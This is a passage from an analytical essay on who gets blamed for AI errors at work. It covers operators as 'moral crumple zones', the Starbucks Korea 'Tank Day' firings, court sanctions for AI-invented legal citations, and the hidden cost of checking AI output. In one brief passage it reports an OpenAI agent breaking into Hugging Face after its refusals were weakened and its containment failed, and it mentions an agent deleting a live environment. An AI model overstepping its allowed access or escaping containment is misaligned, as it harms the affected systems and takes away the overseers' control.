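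One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one misled them into thinking there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

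In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, the plane stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

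Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver behind the wheel. The software failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the system was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

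Elish does not think that operators are blamed after every accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame went to the manufacturer. The machine's operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before the public heard of it. She concludes that operators are most at risk of blame right after a highly publicized accident. She chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed.

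The operators did make mistakes in all three of her main cases, so the concept applies to people who were partly at fault, as long as others had more control and received less blame.

### The dismissals at Starbucks Korea

On 18 May 2026 Starbucks Korea, which the retail conglomerate Shinsegae runs under licence, launched a "Tank Day" promotion for its "Tank" tumblers. 18 May is the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, which South Korea's military dictatorship put down with troops and tanks. The slogan invited customers to put the tumbler on the desk with a "tak". Police used the same sound in 1987 to explain the death of a student they had tortured in custody, claiming that he died after an investigator struck a desk.

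Shinsegae fired Starbucks Korea's chief executive, Sohn Jeong-hyun, within hours of the launch of the "Tank Day" promotion, according to Reuters' *Starbucks Korea CEO fired after ‘Tank Day’ promo evokes brutal crackdown on democracy* (2026). It began an internal investigation the next day. Shinsegae then dismissed the executive in charge and removed five employees from their duties, according to Financial News' *Chung Yong-jin apologizes to the public over Starbucks 'Tank Day' controversy* (2026). It said it would dismiss the five if police found that they had meant to disparage the uprising.

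The employees said the slogan came from a generative AI tool, which they had asked for a phrase to match an existing line about slipping a tumbler into a bag (陳, 2026, *韓星巴克員工認：坦克日文案「靠AI生成」！ 主管沒看附件就放行*). Nobody has confirmed this. Three of the five refused to hand over their phones, and the company's chat system deletes messages after seven days. Malay Mail (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the team had used any of the AI's suggestions.

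Even if the AI wrote the slogan, people made the other choices. The company had settled on the "Tank Day" name and the date by 15 April, according to Inside Retail (2026), and the team added the slogan on 8 May without telling senior managers. Some of the seven people who approved the campaign never opened the attached design, and the company skipped its usual legal review to save time.

This case fits Elish's concept poorly. The employees could have rejected the slogan without penalty, and the approvers only had to open a file. The first person to lose a job was the chief executive, who had the most formal authority over the approval process. The AI tool's reputation hardly benefited either, since the employees' defence drew attention to the tool.

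But Shinsegae did punish people before it knew what had happened, as Elish would expect after a public scandal. Its chairman, Chung Yong-jin, said he took full responsibility, but the mayor of Gwangju accused him of hiding behind his employees. The consequences also reached staff who had no part in the campaign, most of them baristas. Starbucks Korea closed its shops early to put about 24,000 staff through history and sensitivity training, according to *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era* (Engelland, 2026).

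The company's loss was far larger than anything it could have recovered from employees. Starbucks Korea lost 18.4 billion won in the second quarter, compared with an operating profit of 40.3 billion won a year earlier. This was its first quarterly loss since it came to Korea in 1999, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *스타벅스, 한국 상륙 27년 만에 첫 ‘적자’* (2026). Part of the drop came from cancelling a popular summer promotion during the crisis.

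Engelland, who writes about AI for Thomson Reuters, argued in August that the firings had not addressed the underlying problem. The company has since changed its approval process. In November the new chief executive, Shin Dong-woo, said no single department or person was at fault for the failure to screen the campaign. He described a new content-review unit and stricter approvals for the online sales team, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘스타벅스, 탱크데이’ 사태 반년…두 분기 연속 적자 속 신동우 대표의 반전카드는*. The police raided the company's headquarters in August, according to The Korea Times' *Police raid Starbucks Korea over controversial promotional event* (2026), and have not closed their investigation.

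### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts around the world are penalizing lawyers whose filings cite cases that an AI tool made up. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The database listed 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal AI vendor Vaquill (2026).

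Many of these decisions concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings contain invented citations that no judge noticed.

The usual penalty for lawyers is small. Among 18 American decisions about lawyers from late April and early May 2026 in Charlotin's database, nine list a payment, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200 with a median of $2,500. The others mostly brought warnings, struck-out briefs or orders to explain. Judges also sent lawyers on training courses or reported them to the bar. Some penalties are much larger. One lawyer's misconduct in Oregon led to $109,700 in penalties and costs, and a federal appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

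Judges differ on whether the law firm should pay as well. Under the federal rule on signed filings, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court official ordered two large firms to pay about $31,100 but spared the individual lawyers. Two months later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them, but did not punish their firm, which had a policy on AI and had responded quickly.

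Some courts look at how the firm works. In May 2026 a federal court in Maine required a lawyer's firm to adopt procedures and certify them, according to Charlotin. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge, according to ComplianceHub (2026). A firm can also blame the individual lawyer. In 2025 Goldberg Segalla dismissed a partner who had violated firm policy by using ChatGPT in a filing that cited a nonexistent case.

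Invented citations also make work for the other side's lawyers and the court, because somebody has to search for each missing case. Judge Linda Kevins of New York complained in January that such citations waste the lawyers' and the court's time and money, according to Zeta.

Lawyers have much more control than the Three Mile Island operators had. Anyone with access to a legal research service can check in minutes whether a case exists. Yet three of the 18 recent decisions involved specialist legal products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, according to the database, and a lawyer might reasonably trust these more than a general chatbot. The courts still penalized the lawyers. The vendors were not before the court, and a lawyer seeking money from one would face the disclaimers and liability caps in its contract.

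### The case for holding the signer responsible

Professionals who sign their work have long been responsible for errors in it. An engineer who approves a bridge design cannot blame the calculator, and a lawyer cannot blame the trainee who did the research. Clients and judges take the signature as a sign that someone with something to lose has checked the work. Engelland reports that in a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 47% of professionals put final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional.

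Blaming the system would also remove much of the reason to check. If a court accepted "the AI invented it" as an excuse, a lawyer who spent an hour verifying citations would bill more or earn less than a careless competitor, for no benefit. Penalties can't deter the software because, as DeBardeleben points out, it has no career to lose.

This argument is strong where checking is quick and conclusive, as with citations, but weaker where even a careful reviewer would miss the error. It also assumes that people expect the penalty. Riana Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations persist despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Penalties may still help, since more lawyers use AI each year and bad filings might have risen faster without them.

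A fine alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300. A $2,500 fine outweighs that hour only if skipping the check leads to a fine more than 12% of the time. The damage to the lawyer's reputation probably matters more, especially when the judge orders the lawyer to show the decision to the client.

### Executives who answer for systems they do not control

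Senior managers can also be held responsible for more than they control. IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and regions between January and April. Two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Of all respondents, 70% said business teams were introducing technology faster than the IT department could track, and 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to govern it.

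These are self-reports, and executives who may have to explain a failure have a reason to blame others. IBM also sells products for governing AI, so it benefits if executives feel they are losing control. The survey's headline figure does not show what being accountable meant, which could be anything from answering the board's questions to losing a job.

A sales director might buy an AI agent on a company credit card, and the chief information officer might not hear of it until it leaks customer data. She is formally responsible for the company's systems, but she never had a chance to refuse this one. Unlike the Uber driver, she can ask the chief executive to require her approval before any department connects an agent to customer data. If he refuses, he takes over part of the responsibility.

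The surveyed organizations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the previous year that a person had to correct. About 17% were severe, which IBM defined as taking more than four hours to contain. That is roughly nine severe incidents and 45 smaller ones per organization. Most of the smaller ones probably took a few hours of someone's time but didn't lead to anyone losing their job.

### The hours spent checking

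Correcting such incidents, and checking outputs to prevent them, may be the most common burden that AI errors place on employees. Most workers now spend more time checking, editing and updating AI-assisted work, and only a few spend less, according to Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* (2026), which summarizes a report by the employment services company Globalization Partners. Only 23% of the executives in that report were totally confident in AI's accuracy.

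People are poor judges, from memory, of how much time AI saves or loses them. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced software developers. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust surveys of time saved or lost, including Glean's estimate of 6.4 hours lost a week.

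The person who saves time with AI is often not the one who checks the output. In another 2025 survey, researchers from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp asked 1,150 American employees about AI-generated work that looks finished but is not. About 40% had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that dealing with each case took nearly two hours. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are rough because they rely on the employees' own estimates.

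Budgets can hide the work that AI shifts from one department to another. Suppose a marketing team uses AI to save 100 hours of writing a month, and the legal department spends 60 more hours checking the results. The company gains 40 hours, but marketing reports a gain of 100 and the legal department looks slow. If the legal department gets no more staff, its lawyers will read faster or marketing will start skipping their review. Starbucks Korea skipped its legal review to save time.

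BCG's experiment suggests that charging marketing for each review would discourage it from asking for one. It would work better to charge marketing for every AI-assisted text it publishes, whether or not it asks for a review, and give the money to the legal department. Marketing would then save no money by skipping the review.

### Why "autonomous" ends an inquiry early

After an AI agent causes damage, investigators may conclude that it acted autonomously. Even if true, this conclusion explains very little because it covers only the last step. It also makes a better model the obvious remedy, so the people who gave the agent its task and access have no reason to change anything.

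OpenAI's agents chose their own steps when they broke into Hugging Face, but DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue" because, on the available evidence, it was still pursuing the goal it had been given. OpenAI had told it to look for advanced ways to exploit software, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on a containment system that failed. People at OpenAI made each of these decisions and could have made them differently.

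Blaming "human error" can end an inquiry just as early. Elish observes that the term usually means the operator's error, not the designers'. Amazon, for example, blamed its December outage on an engineer's misconfigured permissions, but that doesn't explain why one engineer's mistake was enough to let an agent delete a live environment.

Companies have an incentive to stop at either answer, since both spare the managers who chose the system. Employees may also prefer the first, since it moves blame from people to the AI, much as the "employee" label did in the experiment by Wiles and her colleagues. California's AB 316 bars companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in court, but it does not apply to their internal reports. An organization could adopt a similar rule and keep an investigation open until the report names who set the agent's goal, who approved its access, and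 who received any earlier warnings.

### Matching responsibility to authority and means

A fair rule would hold people responsible for an output only as far as they had the authority to reject it and the means to judge it, including time, information and training.

For example, an organization could decide that an employee answers for an AI output if she had the power to reject it and enough time and information to judge it. If she lacks any of these, she must tell her manager, who then answers for the outputs until he has solved the problem.

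Time is the easiest of these to measure. If a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer can check 80 outputs in an eight-hour day. If her manager assigns her 200 a day, she should answer for errors in the 80 she can check, and he should answer for errors in the other 120, because he decided they could go unchecked.

Under this rule, the lawyers would still be responsible for their citations, and the approvers at Starbucks Korea would still be responsible for not opening the file. The Uber driver would bear part of the blame for looking away, but Uber would bear more blame than it did. Some months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to step in. The chief information officer would not be responsible for an agent she had no power to refuse.

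Reviewers have a duty to speak up beforehand if they lack time, so one who never complained about her workload has a weaker excuse after an error. This answers most of the objection managers may raise, that every reviewer will plead lack of time. But the duty only works if complaining is safe, and a just culture sets the same condition for reporting errors. Junior employees may also not know what a proper check requires, so the organization has to tell them, including roughly how long it takes.

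Licensed professionals have a stricter duty. A lawyer with no time to check a brief can ask the court for an extension or refuse to sign, so lack of time is no excuse. If a partner pressures a junior lawyer to sign anyway, the partner should answer for it too.

Employees cannot prevent some errors, such as a fault in a provider's update that no test revealed. The organization chose to use the system and receives the savings, so it should pay for these errors from a central budget and keep them off the reviewer's record.

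## Why the questions often go unasked

An organization can match responsibility to authority only if it has decided who has authority. In 2026 surveys of managers and executives, many said their organization had not settled this or disagreed about the answer.

### How many organizations have not decided

Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers a study of AI at large American companies by the Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective. The researchers surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). They asked who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. About a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When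 AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About 10% named the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he raises the matter with senior leaders, they most often reply that they had never thought about it. His remark is better evidence that the question goes unasked than the survey percentages are, because the survey question was about who *should* be responsible, and managers can disagree about that even in a company with a clear rule.

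The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks—or breaks through* comes closer to measuring whether organizations have a rule. Of 1,000 executives surveyed in the first half of 2026, 35% said it was still unclear who may challenge or override AI recommendations, and 34% had no consistent way to settle a disagreement between a person and the software. But 77% said employees understand who can challenge AI or escalate a problem. Since 35% and 77% add up to more than 100%, some executives apparently gave both answers.

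Similarly, in a November survey reported in IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), 73% of chief AI officers had defined where human oversight is essential, but only 61% said that decision rights were clear and consistently applied. These organizations had already put someone in charge of AI, and that person was partly assessing their own work, so the share in other organizations may be lower.

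An organization can make somebody responsible for AI in general without settling who answers for a particular error. In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), which covers large organizations in Europe and the Middle East, 98% of executives said their organization had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet the role they most often named as responsible for harm from AI agents, the chief information or technology officer, accounted for only 17% of the answers.

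Boards and executives also disagree about who should lead on AI. Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn't agree*, reports on a survey of 108 board members and executives that the consulting firm Pearl Meyer conducted early in the year. Among board members, 90% said the most senior executives and their direct reports should lead. Among executives, 32% named the senior team as a group, 22% the level below it, 27% individual business leaders, and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and HR. The board members' answer covers the first two of these groups, so the comparable figures are 90% and 54%. McKinsey's 2025 survey on AI found that the chief executive oversaw AI governance in 28% of organizations using AI and the board did in 17%, and that on average two leaders shared the job.

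Many of these figures come from companies that sell AI governance products or advice. They are also self-reported, as *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out about IBM's survey of 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East. The figures are good enough to show that the problem is common, but not to rank its causes.

### Buying software instead of handing over decisions

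A company that hires a claims assistant has to decide whom the assistant reports to and which claims they may approve, but when it buys software to do the same work, it usually checks the price, the security and whether the software works with existing systems. If nobody there sees the purchase as handing over decisions, the company has no reason to ask who may overrule the software.

A manager doesn't have to tell a human assistant everything, because the assistant will probably ask before cancelling a thousand policies. Jai Ganesh of the electronics company Harman International makes this point in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*. Managers and workers rely on each other's judgment about limits and when to escalate, but someone has to spell these out for an AI agent.

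Leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs made this mistake when they treated the chat tools clinicians used for drafting notes like search engines. Nobody has measured how often other organizations make it.

### Trials that become routine

Suppose a retailer lets three employees try AI for drafting replies to customers in January. The trial goes well, and by March the whole team uses it. In May a supervisor lets the software send simple replies by itself, because everyone was approving them anyway. In September the software starts granting refunds. Each step is sensible and too small to need a meeting. In International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, a former trial lawyer who now builds AI says control slips away "one decision at a time" as people hand off work and nobody records who is now responsible for it.

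Senior leaders can encourage this. According to Gerut, Brad Jayne of Pearl Meyer says that leaders often tell employees "Just start using it" without much idea of where they should. In Pearl Meyer's survey, 40% of companies were still piloting AI, and 31% were experimenting or using it ad hoc. When IBM asked executives in Europe and the Middle East what they do if they want to deploy AI before their rules are ready, 56% said they carry on within agreed risk limits and 33% said they wait.

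UAI Notícias' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives in the US, conducted for Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents. Six in ten agreed that the IT department had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organization. But they also said that business units and employees had deployed only a third of agents without IT's supervision. If both figures are about right, IT departments helped set up many agents that they never formally approved. That looks more like gradual drift than staff deliberately bypassing IT.

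### Relying on someone else

The legal department may assume IT has checked who can switch off an agent, IT may assume the business unit has, and the business unit may assume the vendor has. The problem of many hands begins with these assumptions, before anything has gone wrong.

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. A manager who sees that an AI system has no owner is in a less dramatic situation, but may likewise leave the problem to colleagues.

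The answers about blame fit this explanation. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, 20% of workers blamed the user when an AI agent failed, 18% blamed the IT team and 9% blamed the agent's creator. Another 39% said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know. In Workato's survey of IT executives, reported by UAI Notícias, three in four expected IT leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy or harmed a customer. About six in ten said their own team knew less about how the agents worked than staff elsewhere did.

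The seven approvals at Starbucks Korea may be another case, because an approver who knows that six others are checking has less reason to open the file. Engelland points out that nobody thought to ask the AI to read the finished slogan either. But nobody has published what the approvers were thinking, and they may have been busy.

### Staff who keep quiet

Employees often notice a missing rule before managers do, because they have to decide whether to reject an output. They may still not raise it. In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken called this organizational silence, in which most employees know about a problem but do not dare tell their superiors.

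Morrison and Milliken traced employees' silence to managers rather than to timid employees. Managers who fear negative feedback, or who believe that staff are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy, tend to centralize decisions and give staff few ways to comment on them. Employees then compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers.

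In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is a safe place to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. Members of safer teams asked for help and discussed errors more, and their teams performed better. A 2017 meta-analysis of 136 samples by Lance Frazier and colleagues also found that psychological safety is associated with sharing information and learning.

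Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan reported in 2021 that withholding concerns is more closely linked to feeling unsafe, while speaking up is more closely linked to believing that it will make a difference. So an employee who feels safe may still not ask who can switch off the software if she expects no answer.

AI seems to face similar problems. In a study by the IBM Institute for Business Value, 43% of executives said that employees do not feel safe raising concerns about AI outputs. This figure reflects executives' beliefs about their staff, not what staff said. But in a separate survey of 8,400, 52% of employees said that people fail to challenge AI when they should. Those people may be failing to notice errors as well as being afraid to report them.

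Pressure to adopt AI makes a cautious question look like resistance. In IBM's June study of technology executives, 80% said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation. In the survey by Globalization Partners, 62% of business leaders felt pressured by their organizations to use AI, and only 38% found it personally beneficial, according to Help Net Security. Companies can also discourage questions through what they reward. In the IBM study, 81% of executives said their organizations reward employees for building AI skills, but only 64% said they reward employees for questioning an output that seems wrong.

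### Hidden use

A manager cannot decide who should check AI-written reports if she does not know that AI wrote them. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees who used AI at work admitted to hiding it or presenting AI-generated work as their own.

Employees have some reason to keep quiet about using AI. In four experiments published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found that people expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and that participants who evaluated workers did think less of those who used it. Employees may also worry about breaking a rule, or about getting more work if their manager learns how quickly they finish.

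Employers seldom know fully how their employees use AI. In Optro's *As AI Agents Enter Enterprise Workflows, Accountability Becomes the New Competitive Advantage* (2026), 85% of organizations had built AI into their core operations, but only a quarter had a comprehensive view of how employees used it. Optro sells risk and compliance software.

Hidden use explains why nobody sets rules for a chatbot that an employee opens in her own browser, but not why the questions go unasked about systems that the company bought, such as a hiring tool that the whole HR department uses.

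### Written answers and convenient ignorance

A written answer can later become evidence in court. If a company finds in a risk review that reviewers have too little time to check an AI system's outputs, and uses the system anyway, the review will help anyone who sues. In the UnitedHealth case, the court ordered the company to produce its internal AI review board's documents on nH Predict. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but that rule does not usually protect a memo that predicted the accident.

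Company lawyers may therefore advise managers to discuss such matters only in person or in confidential legal advice. A legal duty to publish an assessment can also give companies a reason to avoid one. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission yearly bias audits and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had done so. Some of the others may not use such tools, but employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so a company can reduce its legal risk by concluding that its tools are not covered.

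Not knowing can be useful even without a lawsuit. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this "strategic ignorance". In a 2012 article on the US Food and Drug Administration's licensing of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, she argued that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to have known least about a drug's dangers. Similarly, a sales director who never asks how often the company's chatbot invents discounts can truthfully say that nobody told him.

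In experiments, many people avoid inconvenient information even when it is free. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. When they could see both people's amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version they had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get, and 44% did not click. Linh Vu and colleagues combined similar experiments in a 2023 meta-analysis and found that 40% of participants avoided the information.

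There is little direct evidence that managers deliberately avoid these questions about AI, since a manager who did so would be unlikely to admit it in a survey. More than a third of the IT executives Workato surveyed said their organization would try to resolve a serious AI incident without disclosing it, UAI Notícias reports. That is evidence of hiding problems from other people, which is different from avoiding knowledge of them. In IBM's European and Middle Eastern survey, only 37% of organizations had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. The others may prefer not to know, or the estimate may be hard to make.

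### When leaving the matter open makes sense

Sometimes these questions aren't worth the time it takes to settle them. Suppose ten employees try AI summaries of internal meetings for eight weeks, and one error a week costs $50 to fix. The errors would cost $400. If three managers each spent five hours at $100 an hour deciding who may reject a summary, who hears of errors and who pays for them, that would cost $1,500. They would also be writing rules before they knew what errors the software makes.

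The law also settles some of these questions if the company doesn't. An employer is normally liable to outsiders for what its staff and software do, as Air Canada found, and it can seldom make employees repay a large loss. In the Wharton study, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of managers let AI do work only if a person approves it before it takes effect, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act by itself. Companies in the first two groups at least have someone who formally makes the decision.

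Some experts think companies do not need special arrangements for AI. On the panel assembled by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 69% agreed that holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches, but 25% disagreed, some warning that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people accountable. According to Gerut, Peter Thies of Pearl Meyer thinks executives worry less than boards about AI having a clear owner because so many of them are involved with it. In that survey, 45% of board members but only 22% of executives put clear ownership and decision rights among the three most important conditions for being ready to use AI. A company whose finance team already answers for its own software may not need a separate AI owner.

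This argument is sound for the meeting summaries, but the law determines only who owes money afterwards, not whom an employee should call when the software goes wrong on a Saturday or who may switch it off. The argument also fails once the software can act on many people at once. Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees, described two such cases to Bloomberg, according to Entrepreneur. At a large American retailer, an AI bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because of a mistake in its instructions. At an electronics company, a leading product was listed at an 85% discount for three hours because of a marketing employee's mistake, and more than 700 customers ordered it. If the product normally cost $400 and the company honoured 700 orders, the discounts came to $238,000.

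A company can get the benefits of both by leaving the matter open until a fixed date, or until the software first acts without approval, and requiring a decision then. This also keeps a trial from becoming routine unnoticed.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations may be true of the same company, but they call for different remedies. An anonymous hotline will help staff who are afraid, but it won't solve the problem of managers who think of AI as ordinary software. Researchers could look for evidence of each explanation.

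| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Managers see AI as ordinary software | The company settles who may overrule a contractor's decisions, but not those of AI doing the same work |
| Trials become routine | A dated approval exists for the trial, but none for the wider use |
| Each department relies on another | Managers in the same company name one another when researchers ask them separately |
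| Staff are afraid to ask | An anonymous channel brings in questions that nobody raised openly |
| Staff hide their use of AI | Software logs show much more use than staff report |
| Managers fear lawsuits | Written answers appear once the law keeps them out of court |
| Managers prefer not to know | Managers decline free information about errors, even when nobody could use it in court |

Most existing surveys cannot provide this evidence because they question people from many companies. If a manager at one company blames the employee and a manager at another blames the risk team, both companies may have clear but different rules. Researchers would need to question several people in each company and compare their answers with its documents. Korst's remark does not settle the matter either, because leaders who had deliberately avoided thinking about responsibility would also say that it had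 never crossed their minds.

Fear of lawsuits cannot be the only reason hospitals leave harm unrecorded. A 2005 US federal law keeps many of the safety reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organizations out of court. Federal inspectors still found that hospitals had not recorded about half of the harm events in a 2018 sample, often because staff did not think of them as harm.

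### What gets the questions asked

An AI incident is the most obvious reason to ask these questions, but it often isn't enough. Of the organizations in Europe and the Middle East where an AI incident had reached the board or top executives in the past year, only 40% changed their AI policy in response, according to IBM. Some of the rest may already have had a good policy, or may have fixed the software without changing any rules.

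A legal deadline seems to prompt more companies to act. In the same survey, 41% of executives in the EU said they were speeding up investment in governance ahead of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and another 35% said they were on track with a compliance plan. These answers show that companies are spending money, but not whether they have decided who can stop a system.

The most direct way to get these questions asked is to require somebody to complete a form before using the software. Canada's federal government requires one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for software that makes or helps make administrative decisions about people. It includes questions on who is accountable for the system, whether staff can override its decisions, whether the department logs overrides, and how users can give feedback. A department must consider most of the matters that other organizations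 leave open to complete it honestly. But the form does not cover every use of AI in government, and a department can fill it in without changing how its staff work.

Experience with surgical checklists suggests how much that last problem matters. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced the World Health Organization's checklist. After Ontario pressed all its hospitals to adopt checklists, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of them. One likely reason is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for. An AI form will probably work better if an outsider checks one of the answers, for example by asking the named person to switch the system off.

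Involving someone whose job is to represent staff may also help. IBM's *AI Puts Critical Thinking at the Center of Workforce Priorities* (2026) reports that 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI where the head of HR at least shared responsibility for which decisions stay with people, compared with 43% where HR only gave advice. However, IBM surveyed HR heads and employees separately, and companies that give HR this role may treat their staff better in other ways, so HR's involvement may not explain the difference. The same release reports that 43% of employees said they get the blame when something goes wrong with AI, which gives them a good reason not to draw attention to errors.

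There is stronger evidence that managers can make speaking up feel safer. Silvia Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe ran a randomized experiment with more than 1,000 teams at a global healthcare company. Psychological safety improved when managers held regular individual meetings about each employee's needs. Nobody has tested whether such meetings lead employees to ask who may reject an AI output, or whether managers answer when they do.

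## How each decision changes the other two: a worked example

A company that asks all three questions may still leave them to different departments. Operations decides how much time reviewers get, the complaints team hears of errors, and finance budgets for refunds. Each department's answer can look sensible and still undermine the other two. The home insurer below and all its figures are invented.

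### The insurer

The insurer uses AI to recommend how quickly to send a repair crew to each burst pipe or leaking roof. The software makes 10,000 recommendations a month, and 300 of them wrongly treat an urgent leak as one that can wait. Three reviewers have 480 hours a month between them, or just under three minutes per recommendation, and they catch 120 of the errors. Each of the other 180 leads to a further $2,000 of water damage that the policy does not cover, so policyholders pay $360,000 a month.

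One in ten of the harmed policyholders complains, and the insurer repays those 18 people in full. The rest assume the delay was normal. Reviewers report one in ten of the errors they catch. Managers therefore hear of 18 complaints and 12 reports, and conclude that the software is wrong 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is 3%.

Someone proposes giving reviewers 12 minutes per recommendation, which would let them catch 270 errors. The insurer pays reviewers $50 an hour.

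| Each month | Quick checking | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' hours | 480 | 2,000 |
| Wages | $24,000 | $100,000 |
| Errors that get through | 180 | 30 |
| Policyholders' losses before refunds | $360,000 | $60,000 |
| Refunds | $36,000 | $6,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers never override a correct recommendation.

Careful checking would prevent $300,000 of damage a month and add $76,000 in wages. The insurer declines to do it because its refunds would fall by only $30,000, leaving it $46,000 a month worse off. Policyholders bear the other nine-tenths of the loss but have no say in the decision.

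A manager who cared about policyholders' losses as much as the insurer's own might also decline careful checking. If she believes the software makes 30 errors a month, she will expect careful checking to stop 15 more of them, a benefit of $30,000. When everyone's losses are counted, careful checking is worth its cost if the software is wrong more than 0.76% of the time. Managers believe the error rate is well below that, when it is actually well above.

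Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a break-even rate of this kind for anyone who checks AI drafts. In the model, overestimating the AI's accuracy is worse than underestimating it. Someone who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does can lose nearly five times as much as someone who believes it makes ten times as many. Lijo also had one AI model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the checking model examined seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the prompt gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. Human reviewers may react differently.

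### Changing one arrangement at a time

Each row of the next table changes one arrangement and keeps the others the same. The table assumes that penalties for overriding the AI halve the number of errors reviewers reject, regardless of how much time they have, and that easy, confidential reporting raises the share of caught errors they report from 10% to 90%.

| Change | Errors that get through with quick checking | Errors managers know of | Refunds the insurer would save by checking carefully |
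|---|---|---|---|
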